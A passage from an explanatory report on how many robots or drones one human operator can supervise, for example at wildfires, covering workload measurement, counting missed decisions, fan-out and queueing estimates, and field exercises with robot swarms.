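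However, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) point out in *Attune* that eye tracking alone cannot determine why an operator's attention moved from one robot to another. Their tool plays the recording back and prompts the operator to explain the shift. Other equipment can also interfere with eye tracking. The operators in the field exercise wore virtual-reality headsets, which left no room for the eye tracker, and a breathing mask could cause the same difficulty.

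Blood flow in the brain can also indicate workload. A sensor on the forehead shines near-infrared light through the skull and detects changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, with a delay of several seconds. Helmets, sweat and movement can disturb the signal. Singh and colleagues instead used 32 electrodes to measure the brain's electrical activity. Some of the faster brain waves grew stronger under load, but adding these signals to the heart data did not raise the best accuracy, so an electrode cap is hard to justify at a fire.

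In the first game study, software combined heart, eye and keyboard data from ten-second periods to tell whether each period came from a high- or low-scoring mission. It was right 74% of the time after correcting for the unequal sizes of the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. In the follow-up study, no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and accuracy was about 67%. When the researchers applied the software to 26 new participants, its pattern of errors changed significantly.

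Accuracy also falls when software is tested on data recorded later than its training data. Singh and colleagues could distinguish easy from hard missions with 75% accuracy when they mixed data from the whole session, but with only 60% accuracy when they trained the software on the first half and tested it on the second. A real system always has to work on later data than it learned from, so a buyer should ask for accuracy measured on later data.

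### The Heard and Adams algorithm

Jamison Heard and Julie Adams designed an algorithm to estimate an operator's workload in unpredictable settings such as disaster response. It does not rely on brain sensors or eye trackers. It estimates several kinds of workload separately, because an operator who is talking too much needs different help from one who has too much to watch.

1. The operator wears a microphone and a chest strap that records heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and posture. A noise meter stands nearby.
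2. The software takes the last 30 seconds of each signal and calculates its mean, variance, average gradient and slope. The last two show whether the signal is rising or falling.
3. Separate neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, estimate four kinds of load. Cognitive load comes from heart rate, its variability and changes in noise. Physical load comes from heart rate, breathing and posture. Auditory load comes from changes in noise, and speech load from the rate, loudness, pitch and amount of talking.
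4. Visual load comes from a model of the task, since no sensor measures it.
5. The software adds the five estimates with equal weight and puts the total on a scale from 0 to 100. It produces a new total every five seconds.
6. A total of 25 or less counts as underload, and 60 or more as overload.

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, ran the algorithm live so that a system could act on its workload estimates while people worked. But the estimates depend heavily on the task model, which analysts build in IMPRINT Pro by giving each activity a fixed value, such as 4 for the speech load of a conversation. The algorithm's networks learned from these values, so agreement between the algorithm and the model does not prove that the networks measure a person's actual workload.

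The visual estimate is the weakest part for an operator watching drones. In the field exercise, Adams and colleagues replaced missing components with average values from the model and used this formula:

Total = 100 × (measured load + assumed load) ÷ 70.4

The model expresses workload as a percentage of 70.4, its highest possible total. Suppose the sensors give a measured load of 30. Adding an assumed visual load of 8 gives 54%, which is normal, but adding 13 gives 61%, which is overload. The assumed value can therefore decide the result, even though it doesn't change with the number of screens the operator is watching or how busy they are.

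The method also raises low totals proportionally more than high ones. None of the 12,181 usable estimates from the exercise fell into the underload range. That may be correct for a busy exercise, but a service should not trust the same method to detect when an operator's attention drifts on a quiet night shift.

The exercise was the first use of these sensors outside a laboratory. The noise meter kept failing because of a default setting, so only 21.9% of its readings across five shifts were usable. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress also seems to have affected the results. At the start of one shift, when important visitors were present, the algorithm estimated an operator's physical load at about 61, although the operator was moving far too little to explain it.

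### Estimating workload from speech

Speech is a convenient way to measure workload because operators already wear microphones. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes tests of an improved method for estimating workload from speech, which analyses five seconds of sound at a time and updates every second. Thirty people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and answered radio calls, and 18 others worked beside a robot on disaster tasks such as searching for hazardous materials.

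The researchers compared the estimates with the task model and hoped for an error below 5%. They expressed the error as a percentage of the model's average value, so it can exceed 100%.

| Test | Error on all data | Error on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, second day | 279% | 49% |
| People new to the software | 330% | 25% |
| Trained on the aircraft task, tested on the disaster tasks | 214% | 61% |
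| Trained on the disaster tasks, tested on the aircraft task | 302% | 40% |

The filtered data include only moments when the model and the software agreed on whether the person was speaking. Fortune and colleagues blame much of the error in the unfiltered data on the model, which placed every reply at a set time, although some people replied late and some missed the call altogether. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it means the filter removed some of the late and missed replies that a fire service would want to detect.

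The filtered results also varied with workload. For the same people on the second day, the error was below 0.5% at normal load and overload but 155% at underload. The researchers think the software treated simple speech as complex speech. The software may mostly have learned to tell talking from silence, which is useful for measuring how busy the radio is but is a poor measure of how hard the operator is thinking. The test also covered only English and did not include breathing masks or fireground noise.

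Most of this research took place indoors, so the last column below is partly a judgement based on how each method works.

| Method | What it can detect | Delay | Heat, noise and protective gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Overall load, as the operator remembers it | Until the mission ends | Usable once the operator can stop |
| One-question rating | Changes during a mission | The gap between questions | Noise can drown out the question |
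| Secondary task | Shrinking spare capacity | Seconds to minutes | Noise affects spoken tasks; gloves affect keypads |
| Heart signals | A mixture of effort, stress, heat and exercise | Up to about five minutes | Straps fit under gear, but heat distorts the readings |
| Eye movements | Where the operator looks | Under a second | Masks and headsets may leave no room |
| Brain blood flow | Activity near the surface of the brain | Several seconds | Helmets, sweat and movement interfere |
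| Speech | When and how much the operator talks | About five seconds | Noise and masks distort the voice |

The figure for heart signals comes from Fortune and colleagues, who held each level of workload for five minutes so the body had time to respond. Shorter measuring windows give results sooner, but those results may still reflect what the operator was doing a few minutes earlier.

### Why a workload score does not show safety

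Workload ratings, body signals and performance often don't match. In the first game study, participants who gave higher NASA-TLX scores tended to put out fewer fires, but the correlation was only −0.42 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload* describes an experiment with 21 US Naval Academy students in a flight simulator. Some students' brain signals showed a rising workload, but their flying did not get worse. They may have kept up by making more effort, which can work for a while.

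During the shift with the visitors, the algorithm estimated the operator's workload at about 61 at 10:43, just inside the overload range. The operator's own ratings came to 39 on a similar scale. Whether a supervisor would have sent help depended on which number they looked at. Neither number measures whether the operator had missed a decision.

Workload measures can help explain why operators miss things. If an operator overlooks a spot fire, a high workload score suggests they had too many tasks, while a low one suggests that their attention had drifted or that the display obscured the fire. Steadily rising workload is also a reason to reduce the load before the operator makes a mistake, even if they have missed nothing so far.

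Overall performance scores can hide misses too. Heard and colleagues scored participants on four simultaneous tasks, put each result on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them. Someone who did three tasks perfectly but scored 0.6 on the fourth would get 0.9 overall. If the fourth task were confirming spot fires, that average would hide a dangerously low score.

### Counting missed decisions

To count missed decisions, a service has to know how many decisions the operator needed to make. In an exercise, it can stage events that call for a decision, such as lighting a brazier behind a crew's position, inserting a recorded heat image into a drone's video, or simulating a low battery. Safety staff need to know about every staged event, and nobody should stage one during a real emergency.

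Each event needs a deadline, which the service sets beforehand by working back from when the harm would occur. Suppose a spot fire would reach the crew's way out in 12 minutes, the crew needs eight minutes to leave, and passing on the warning takes one. The operator then has three minutes to confirm the fire, and a correct answer after four minutes still counts as a miss.

The log should record when the event began, when the robot reported it, when the operator looked at it, and when the operator decided. Robinson and colleagues recorded similar times for the hidden objects in their search missions. In one mission, a robot detected a helmet and the operator opened the image 12 seconds later, but the log contains no report time. Without the separate entries, someone could easily blame the robot for missing the helmet.

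Suppose a service plants 50 events in an exercise and the robots report 40 of them. The operator answers 33 in time, answers three late, lets the default decide two, and never responds to two. The operator has missed seven of 40 decisions, or 17.5%. If nobody notices the ten unreported events either, the whole team has missed 17 of 50, or 34%. The first figure measures how well the operator handles reports and the second how well the service is protected. Wrong answers given in time should be counted separately. The exercise should also include false alarms, such as sun-heated rocks, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by confirming every report.

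The pace of events in a test has to match the job. In Singh and colleagues' study, the drones sent a request for help every 21 to 24 seconds, each with a beep. That resembles a busy fire. But because people who know that another event is coming will look for it, the study reveals little about how operators would perform on a night watch, when the only warm patch in two hours appears without a sound.

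Planted events show that an operator missed something, but not always why. Pauses can help. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions. For the wildfire operator, they might be:

- Which drone last showed a warm patch, and where was it?
- Is the patch in front of the crew or behind them?
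- Which road will the fire reach first if the wind holds?

The questions cover seeing, understanding and predicting in turn, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulation's record. It would also be worth asking who is steering each robot, given the confusion in the robot game.

Pausing a run to question the operator interrupts the work, and the questions can hint at what to watch. Pauses are therefore better used in separate runs from those used to count missed decisions. In a live exercise, where nobody can stop the fire, an instructor can ask one question by radio instead, although answering it gives the operator another task.

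### How many planted events are enough

An operator who misses nothing in a small test may still miss decisions in the long run. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of handling 30 planted events without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 21% for an operator who misses 5% of decisions in the long run, and about 4% for one who misses 10%.

The usual 95% limit is the miss rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

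(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of events. For 30 events, p is 9.5%, so the true miss rate could still be about one in ten. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Planted events, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a service needs 299 events without a miss, or 473 if there is a single miss. At ten events an hour, 300 events take 30 hours of exercises, which is feasible in a simulator. At one event every two hours, the pace of a quiet night watch, they take 600 hours, which few services could manage. Any claim of a miss rate below 1% for such work should therefore be treated with caution.

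The calculation assumes that the events are independent and resemble those at real fires. Showing operators the same warm patch 300 times would mostly test whether they can recognise that patch. Pooling 30 events from each of ten operators gives a limit for the group's average, but the weakest operator could be considerably worse.

In a small test, response times reveal more than a count of missed decisions. Suppose an operator has three minutes to answer each report and answers all 30 in time. If every answer arrives within 40 seconds, the operator has plenty of time to spare. But if six arrive in the last ten seconds before the deadline, the operator would probably miss some decisions at a slightly busier fire.

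## Estimating how many robots one operator can supervise

An operator whose answers keep arriving just before the deadline probably has as many robots as they can handle. A service could find the limit by adding robots in exercises until the operator's decisions come late, but it usually has to decide much earlier how many robots to buy and how many people to train. It can make a first estimate from only two durations, both of which it can measure with a single robot.

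### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it before leaving it alone again. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposes neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and introduces fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one operator can keep working acceptably.

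Suppose each of the wildfire operator's drones can follow the fire edge for 240 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 40 seconds to look at the situation and give one. While the first drone is working, the operator has time to attend to 240 ÷ 40 = 6 others. Counting the first drone as well makes seven:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 240 ÷ 40 + 1 = 7

Interaction time is hard to measure because a stopwatch can't show when the operator started thinking about a drone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore also describe how to measure fan-out directly, and then use the equation to work out how much effort each interaction takes.

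Neglect time depends on the fire as well as the drone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a robot's tolerance of neglect to calculate how much time its operator has for other robots. If rising wind means that the operator has to check each drone after 60 seconds instead of 240, fan-out falls from 7 to 60 ÷ 40 + 1 = 2.5. A service that measures neglect time on a calm day will therefore buy more drones than its operators can supervise in wind.

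### Adding the time robots spend waiting

With seven drones, the formula leaves the operator no spare time. This works only if each drone needs attention at exactly the moment the operator finishes with the previous one, and the operator notices immediately. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrected this by adding the time a robot spends waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention.

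If each drone waits 20 seconds per cycle, the estimate becomes:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 240 ÷ (40 + 20) + 1 = 5

Waiting counts as interaction time even though the operator is not working on the drone while it waits. Adding the 20 seconds to the neglect time instead would raise the estimate to 7.5, and a slow operator would appear able to supervise more drones than a quick one. Cummings and Mitchell treat the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

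In a test of the idea, 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each supervised four simulated military drones through two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Queueing caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while problems the operator had not noticed caused 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one.

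Including the waiting times reduced the estimated number of drones one operator could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, a human-on-the-loop design in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Waiting times therefore lowered the estimate even when the drones could act without approval. In another version, the software predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

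Only three people used each version, so the percentages could easily change in a larger experiment. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever it existed and the operator was doing nothing, which could include some time spent thinking. Even so, unnoticed problems took up so much more time than queues that a service should probably help operators notice requests before trying to make them answer faster.

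### Treating requests as a queue

The 20-second wait above was an assumption. The actual wait depends on the number of drones, because each one can delay the others. Requests also come at irregular times, so two can arrive together even if the operator is idle for much of the mission. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the resulting wait.

Suppose five drones have neglect and interaction times that vary randomly around the same averages of 240 and 40 seconds. The usual simplification is that both times follow an exponential distribution, which makes a drone equally likely to need help in the next second however long it has been working. Suppose also that the operator notices each request immediately and handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival.

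1. When no drone needs attention, any of the five can make a request, so requests arrive at a rate of 5 ÷ 240 per second. Once there is a request, the operator clears it at a rate of 1 ÷ 40 per second.
2. Over a long mission, the number of drones needing attention has to go from zero to one as often as it goes from one to zero. The chance that one drone needs attention is therefore 5 × 40 ÷ 240 = 0.833 times the chance that none does.
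3. With one drone stopped, four can still make requests. The chance that two need attention is 4 × 40 ÷ 240 = 0.667 times the chance for one, or 0.556 times the chance for none. Continuing in the same way gives 0.278 for three drones, 0.093 for four and 0.015 for five.
4. Including 1 for no drones, these figures add up to 2.775. The operator is therefore free 1 ÷ 2.775 = 36% of the time and busy for the other 64%.
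5. An operator who is busy 64% of the time finishes a request about every 62.5 seconds, so each of the five drones gets a turn about every 313 seconds. Subtracting 240 seconds of work and 40 of interaction leaves an average wait of 33 seconds.

The same steps give the figures for other team sizes. The last column also depends on the probability that a given number of requests are already in the queue.

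| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 6 s | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 13 s | 8% |
| 4 | 53% | 22 s | 13% |
| 5 | 64% | 33 s | 21% |
| 6 | 74% | 46 s | 30% |
| 7 | 81% | 64 s | 40% |
| 8 | 88% | 84 s | 51% |

If the operator has to start on each request within a minute, seven drones are too many. The average request would wait 64 seconds, even though the simple formula allowed seven drones and the operator would still be free 19% of the time. With five drones the average wait is acceptable, but one request in five still waits more than a minute. A service that could accept only one late start in 20 would have to limit each operator to two drones.

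The queue also shows that the corrected fan-out of five was slightly too high. With five drones, the average wait is 33 seconds instead of the assumed 20, which lowers the fan-out to 4.3. With four drones, the wait is 22 seconds and the fan-out is 4.9, so four is the largest team the formula allows when the wait is calculated for each team size.

Delays can easily be worse in a real fire, because the calculation assumes that drones request help independently, and a wind shift affects all of them. If five drones request help at once, the last one waits an average of 160 seconds while the operator deals with the other four. If the wind also cuts the average neglect time to 60 seconds, the same five drones keep the operator busy 99% of the time and wait an average of 103 seconds. The team therefore has to be small enough for the operator to handle a wind shift, even if that leaves the operator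 with little to do beforehand.

The search missions by Robinson and colleagues also suggest that the queueing estimate is optimistic. Their two experts supervised only three or four robots each and took more than a minute on average to look at a detection, although they had no incentive to hurry.

### The 70% limit

The second column of the table gives utilisation, the fraction of time the operator spends on tasks that demand a response. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when utilisation was above 70%. If 70% is taken as the limit, the wildfire operator could supervise five drones but not six.

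Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the figure back to simulations of air traffic control that Schmidt published in 1978, in which delays grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found a similar limit in an experiment where people redirected cruise missiles. Their performance fell significantly when utilisation exceeded 70%. The limit appeared again in a 2010 study of people controlling several drones.

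The limit is a useful rule of thumb, but there may be nothing special about 70%. In the simplest kind of queue, where requests keep coming at the same rate however many are already waiting, the average wait is:

Average wait = interaction time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The delay is 1.9 times the interaction time at 65% utilisation and 3 times at 75%, so it can grow quickly in this range even if the operator works as well as before.

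Lee and colleagues ran their own test with 28 students, who set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Periods of continuous work alternated with breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds. The chance of an error rose steadily with utilisation, with no sudden jump at 70%:

Chance of an error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

This gives 32% at the utilisation for five drones and 35% at the utilisation for seven. The students were new to the task and made many errors even when they had just rested, so the small difference does not show that supervising seven drones is safe. Lee and colleagues measured utilisation from the start of the latest break, while the earlier studies averaged it over whole sessions, so their result does not directly test the 70% limit. It does suggest that a service should not treat 69% as safe and 71% as dangerous.

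Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a computer simulation of several operators sharing a team of robots. Their results suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, which is some evidence for leaving more slack. For a fire service, the waiting times are a better guide than utilisation because the service can compare them with the deadline for each decision.

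### Experiments with 4 to 24 robots

Researchers in Pittsburgh tested team size more directly in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), giving participants 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots to search a damaged building for victims. Participants chose the robots' paths and controlled their cameras. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots but worsened from 8 to 12. Each increase in team size raised participants' workload and reduced each robot's contribution. The researchers put the limit for direct human control between 8 and 12 robots.

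They then wanted to know which part of the job was using up the operators' attention. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), one group did the whole job, a second only directed the robots to explore, and a third only looked for victims through the cameras while the robots followed preset paths. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) gives the clearest result. With 12 robots, people doing the whole job found only half as many victims as people who only looked for them, but explored about as much ground as people who only directed exploration.

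So navigation limited the number of robots one operator could supervise, and the researchers concluded that it was the best part to automate. This fits the fan-out formula, since a robot that plans its own route can go longer without attention. Changing the type of video made much less difference. In *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), people who looked through stored pictures performed about as well as people who watched live video, whether they had 4, 8 or 12 robots. Live video was only slightly better for marking where the victims were.

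The group then automated the navigation. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien recruited 60 people with no experience of controlling robots and gave each pair 25 minutes to search an office building with 24 simulated robots. Half the pairs set points on a map for the robots to drive to. For the other half, the robots planned their own routes, and the participants only had to look for victims and free stuck robots.

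| Average per pair | People chose the routes | Robots chose the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 s | 31 s |

The pairs who chose the routes themselves could not keep all 24 robots busy. On average, they gave 7.7 robots a single set of points and no further instructions, and gave 4.3 robots no instructions at all. Automation got these robots moving, and the extra ground they covered explains the additional victims found, because the number found per square metre was nearly the same with and without automation.

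Automation also produced more misses. The robots moved almost constantly, so victims passed across the screens faster than two people could check them. If the researchers had reported only the number of victims found, the automated system would have looked better in every way. A service that automates its drones' routes should expect the same trade-off and count the warm patches that leave the screen unchecked as well as those operators confirm.

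In all of these experiments, operators had to both monitor the robots and respond to them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes an experiment on monitoring alone, in which 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated driverless vehicles in a suburban setting. The researchers, at Coventry University, note that earlier estimates range from two to 12 vehicles per person, mostly because the interactions in different studies varied so much in length and difficulty. Their own estimate is five, according to TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*. An operator who also has to give instructions would presumably manage fewer, and driverless cars on suburban roads move in a more orderly way than drones over a fire.

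### One commander and more than 100 robots

Adams and colleagues reached a very different number in the military field exercise of November 2021, concluding that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types. The robots, small ground vehicles and drones, had to search buildings at a US Army site built to resemble a town, find a target and secure it. Devices representing enemies disabled any robot that came too close.

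The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Commanders mostly gave group orders, such as to survey a particular building, and software chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, tried to get around obstacles without help, and could swap places when a drone's battery ran low. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so the commander could start many orders with a few signals. On 16 November, a plan with eight group orders launched most of the fleet.

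That day the commander had 91 physical robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day, a commander had more than 100 robots working at once, but all were simulated because the radio network was failing. Two commanders shared the shift with the largest physical fleet, 140 robots. In the shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, no single commander had 100 physical robots moving at once.

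The algorithm that estimates workload from body signals and speech produced 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts. It classed 377 of them as overload, which is 3.1%. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The average also combines very different shifts:

| Shift | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in the overload range |
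|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 1 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | 1 | More than 80 physical, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 2 | 91 physical, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 2 | Up to 125, mostly simulated | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 1 | 31 physical | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 2 | 27 physical | 2.3% |

The number of robots does not explain these differences. The first commander had the highest share of overload with only 26 simulated robots, and almost none three days later with more than three times as many. The commanders' tasks seem to have mattered more. The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the commander was trying to get orders through while the network and software kept failing. The longest on the day before lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was working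 out which robots were still active, which were disabled and which drones needed new batteries.

The result may not apply to a fire service's own operators. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, had helped build the system and used its controls for three to eight hours a week. One person gave the orders to a large swarm, but a crew changed the batteries, watched for danger near the robots, ran the software that assigned them and relayed messages.

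The commanders also had much less to look at than a wildfire operator would. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. Instead, the robots recognised printed tags that stood for people, bombs and clues, and the software put a symbol on the map, so the commanders did not have to interpret images to decide, for example, whether a warm patch was a fire or a rock. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few video feeds, could increase the workload.

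The 3.1% is uncertain because the algorithm used an assumed visual load and stress seems to have inflated some of its other estimates. The assumed value came from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, so if watching a swarm is harder, the true share of overload could be higher. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they did not count missed decisions, so it is unclear from the exercise whether the commanders kept up with everything that required their attention.

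### Why group commands allow more robots

Fan-out assumes that every robot needs its own share of the operator's time. This assumption fails for group commands, because ordering 20 drones to search a valley can take as little time as ordering two. The operator's work then depends mainly on the number of groups, but also partly on the number of robots, since any of them can get stuck or lose its signal and need individual help.

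Suppose the wildfire operator has three groups of drones, and each group needs a 40-second command every 280 seconds, as a single drone did before. Each drone also has a problem of its own once an hour, which takes another 40 seconds to sort out. The share of time the operator is busy is:

Utilisation = 3 × 40 ÷ 280 + number of drones × 40 ÷ 3,600

The three groups take up 43% of the operator's time however large they are. Problems with individual drones bring the total to 56% for 12 drones, about 70% for 24, and an impossible 110% for 60. In this example, group commands raise the limit from five drones to about 24, and only more reliable drones would raise it further. The calculation leaves out waiting time and assumes that the number of drones stays the same during the mission.

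Both commanders in the field exercise said that choosing particular vehicles for an order added to their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error. On one shift, the first commander had to select only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Placing a ground robot within about two feet of a target was also slow. When the software could not choose the robots, the commanders no longer had time to think about the mission as a whole.

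Robots that have to work together are harder still to supervise. If two drones must lift a hose together, the operator has to coordinate them as well as instruct each one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which controlling two robots pushing a box together took all of a person's attention. Group commands solve this only if the robots can coordinate by themselves.

An operator commanding a group also needs to know where it is. When the network slowed down in the field exercise, the positions on the commander's map were at least half a minute out of date, and the first commander described giving orders anyway as "flying blind". At a fire, drones can fly far in half a minute, and the operator can't tell from an old position whether one has flown into smoke.

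### Commands that work on the shape of a group

Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, studied a more extreme case, in which the operator could not command the group's members at all. Their 24 participants, working in virtual reality, used a single robot as a sheepdog to drive a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals moved away from the robot and tended to stay near each other.

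Each participant tried two ways of controlling the robot. In one, they steered it continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for commands that shepherds give to dogs: circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, or stop. The software drew a boundary around the flock and recalculated where the robot should go as the flock changed shape. To drive the animals forward, for example, it placed the robot on the side of the flock away from the pen.

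Participants penned an average of 20 animals in 90 seconds with the shepherd's commands, compared with 10 with the joystick. Their NASA-TLX workload fell from 11.87 with the joystick to 9.66 with the commands, on a 21-point scale. This drop was modest given that the number of animals penned doubled. Participants still had to watch the flock and decide when to change commands, and the time limit was the same. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, mostly because it gave them more control, and 14 suggested combining the two methods.

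The study supports giving commands about where a group should go and leaving the detailed movements to software. It does not show how many robots a person can supervise, because it used only one. The ground was flat and empty, the software always knew where every animal was, and most participants came from a university. Smoke, hills and lost signals would make it much harder to draw the boundary around a real group.

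When the animals were less inclined to stay together, the flock sometimes split, and a single stray could shift the calculated centre and send the robot to the wrong place. Yadav and colleagues solved this by leaving separate groups of one or two animals out of the calculation. This works in a game where every animal is worth one point, but when a group of drones is searching for people, a drone that has left the others may have found somebody, so the software should report it to the operator instead of ignoring it.

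## Preventing missed decisions when the operator has too much to do

A team of robots that an operator can manage on an average day can still overload that person when a fire changes. Even one robot can overload an operator if the job is difficult enough.

### Overload with a single robot

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe run by KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation. The researchers took part as trainee operators. KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, so each operator drove one robot by hand. A smaller robot with its own operator followed the main one to provide an outside view.

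In the main mission, the operator drove the robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room and hooked a wire loop over the door handle. Opening the door meant moving the arm while reversing the robot. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container, and drive out again. The mission took about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainees needed extra help. A safety spotter standing near the robot had to help the operator get it out, which would not be possible in a room that was really contaminated.

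Chiou and colleagues concluded that the main limit on performance was the demand on the operator's attention. This demand came from interpreting narrow, delayed camera images while steering the robot and its arm. As trainees tired, they made many unnecessary movements, a sign of fatigue that a supervisor can spot by watching the robot.

The researchers recommend variable autonomy as a remedy. They relied on their own notes, photos and informal conversations because they did not want formal measurements to interfere with the exercise. This evidence supports the claim that driving a robot by hand can overload a person, but the exercise included no automated robot for comparison.

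### Requests that wait past their deadlines

With several robots, requests start to queue, and waits can grow quickly, as the earlier queueing calculation shows. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether the way a system presents the queue makes a difference. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants searched a simulated office building for victims while the robots followed preset paths. When a robot failed, the participant had to drive it to its next waypoint.

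In the first experiment, each participant supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one had a panel listing every failed robot, and one showed alarms one at a time in order of arrival. With the full list, failed robots waited a combined 933 seconds before the participant selected them, compared with 1,120 seconds for single alarms and 1,210 without alarms. Robots with a victim in view also waited less. The number of victims found did not differ significantly.

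The second experiment used eight robots and failures that took different times to repair. Showing participants only the quickest repair should in theory clear the most requests, but it did not significantly increase the number of victims found or shorten the time taken to respond to failures. Participants who could see every alarm failed to mark 15 victims who had appeared on camera, compared with 13 for those shown the quickest repair first and 11 for those shown failures in order of arrival. Perhaps the full list of failures drew attention away from the cameras. A supervisor can monitor the age of the oldest unanswered request and the time left to answer it.

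In a hospital simulation described in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), adding two robots increased late deliveries by 0.37 percentage points and late urgent deliveries by 0.82 points. The robots needed help from staff and had to wait for it.

A real surge can be much larger. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers.

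### The cost of switching between robots

An operator who turns to another robot has to work out where it is, what it is doing and what it needs. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes this problem in an underground robot competition. After selecting a robot, the team's supervisor often had to request its map or sensor data and wait for them to arrive before he could choose its next goal. This delay, together with checking reports of found objects, overloaded him.

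*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports tests in which expert operators handled five ground robots along a fence. Navigating the robots while watching for obstacles and hazards was too complicated for one person, which the researchers attributed to major switching costs. The same operators could manage all five video feeds when watching them was their only task. They took an average of 5 seconds to identify an obstacle and missed 4%, close to the 4 seconds and 3% in the study's initial arrangement.

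Operators may also switch tasks more easily when they choose when to do so. In the second experiment by Lewis and colleagues, participants took about 50% longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot when alarms appeared one at a time in order of arrival than when they could choose from the full list. Lewis, Chien and colleagues suggest in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* that losing this choice might explain why people gained nothing from guidance that should have helped.

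A supervisor can watch for signs that an operator may have too much to do, such as selecting a robot and moving on to another without doing anything with it, or repeatedly asking which drone sent a picture. Letting that operator finish with one robot before raising a less urgent matter has little downside.

### Attention locked onto one problem

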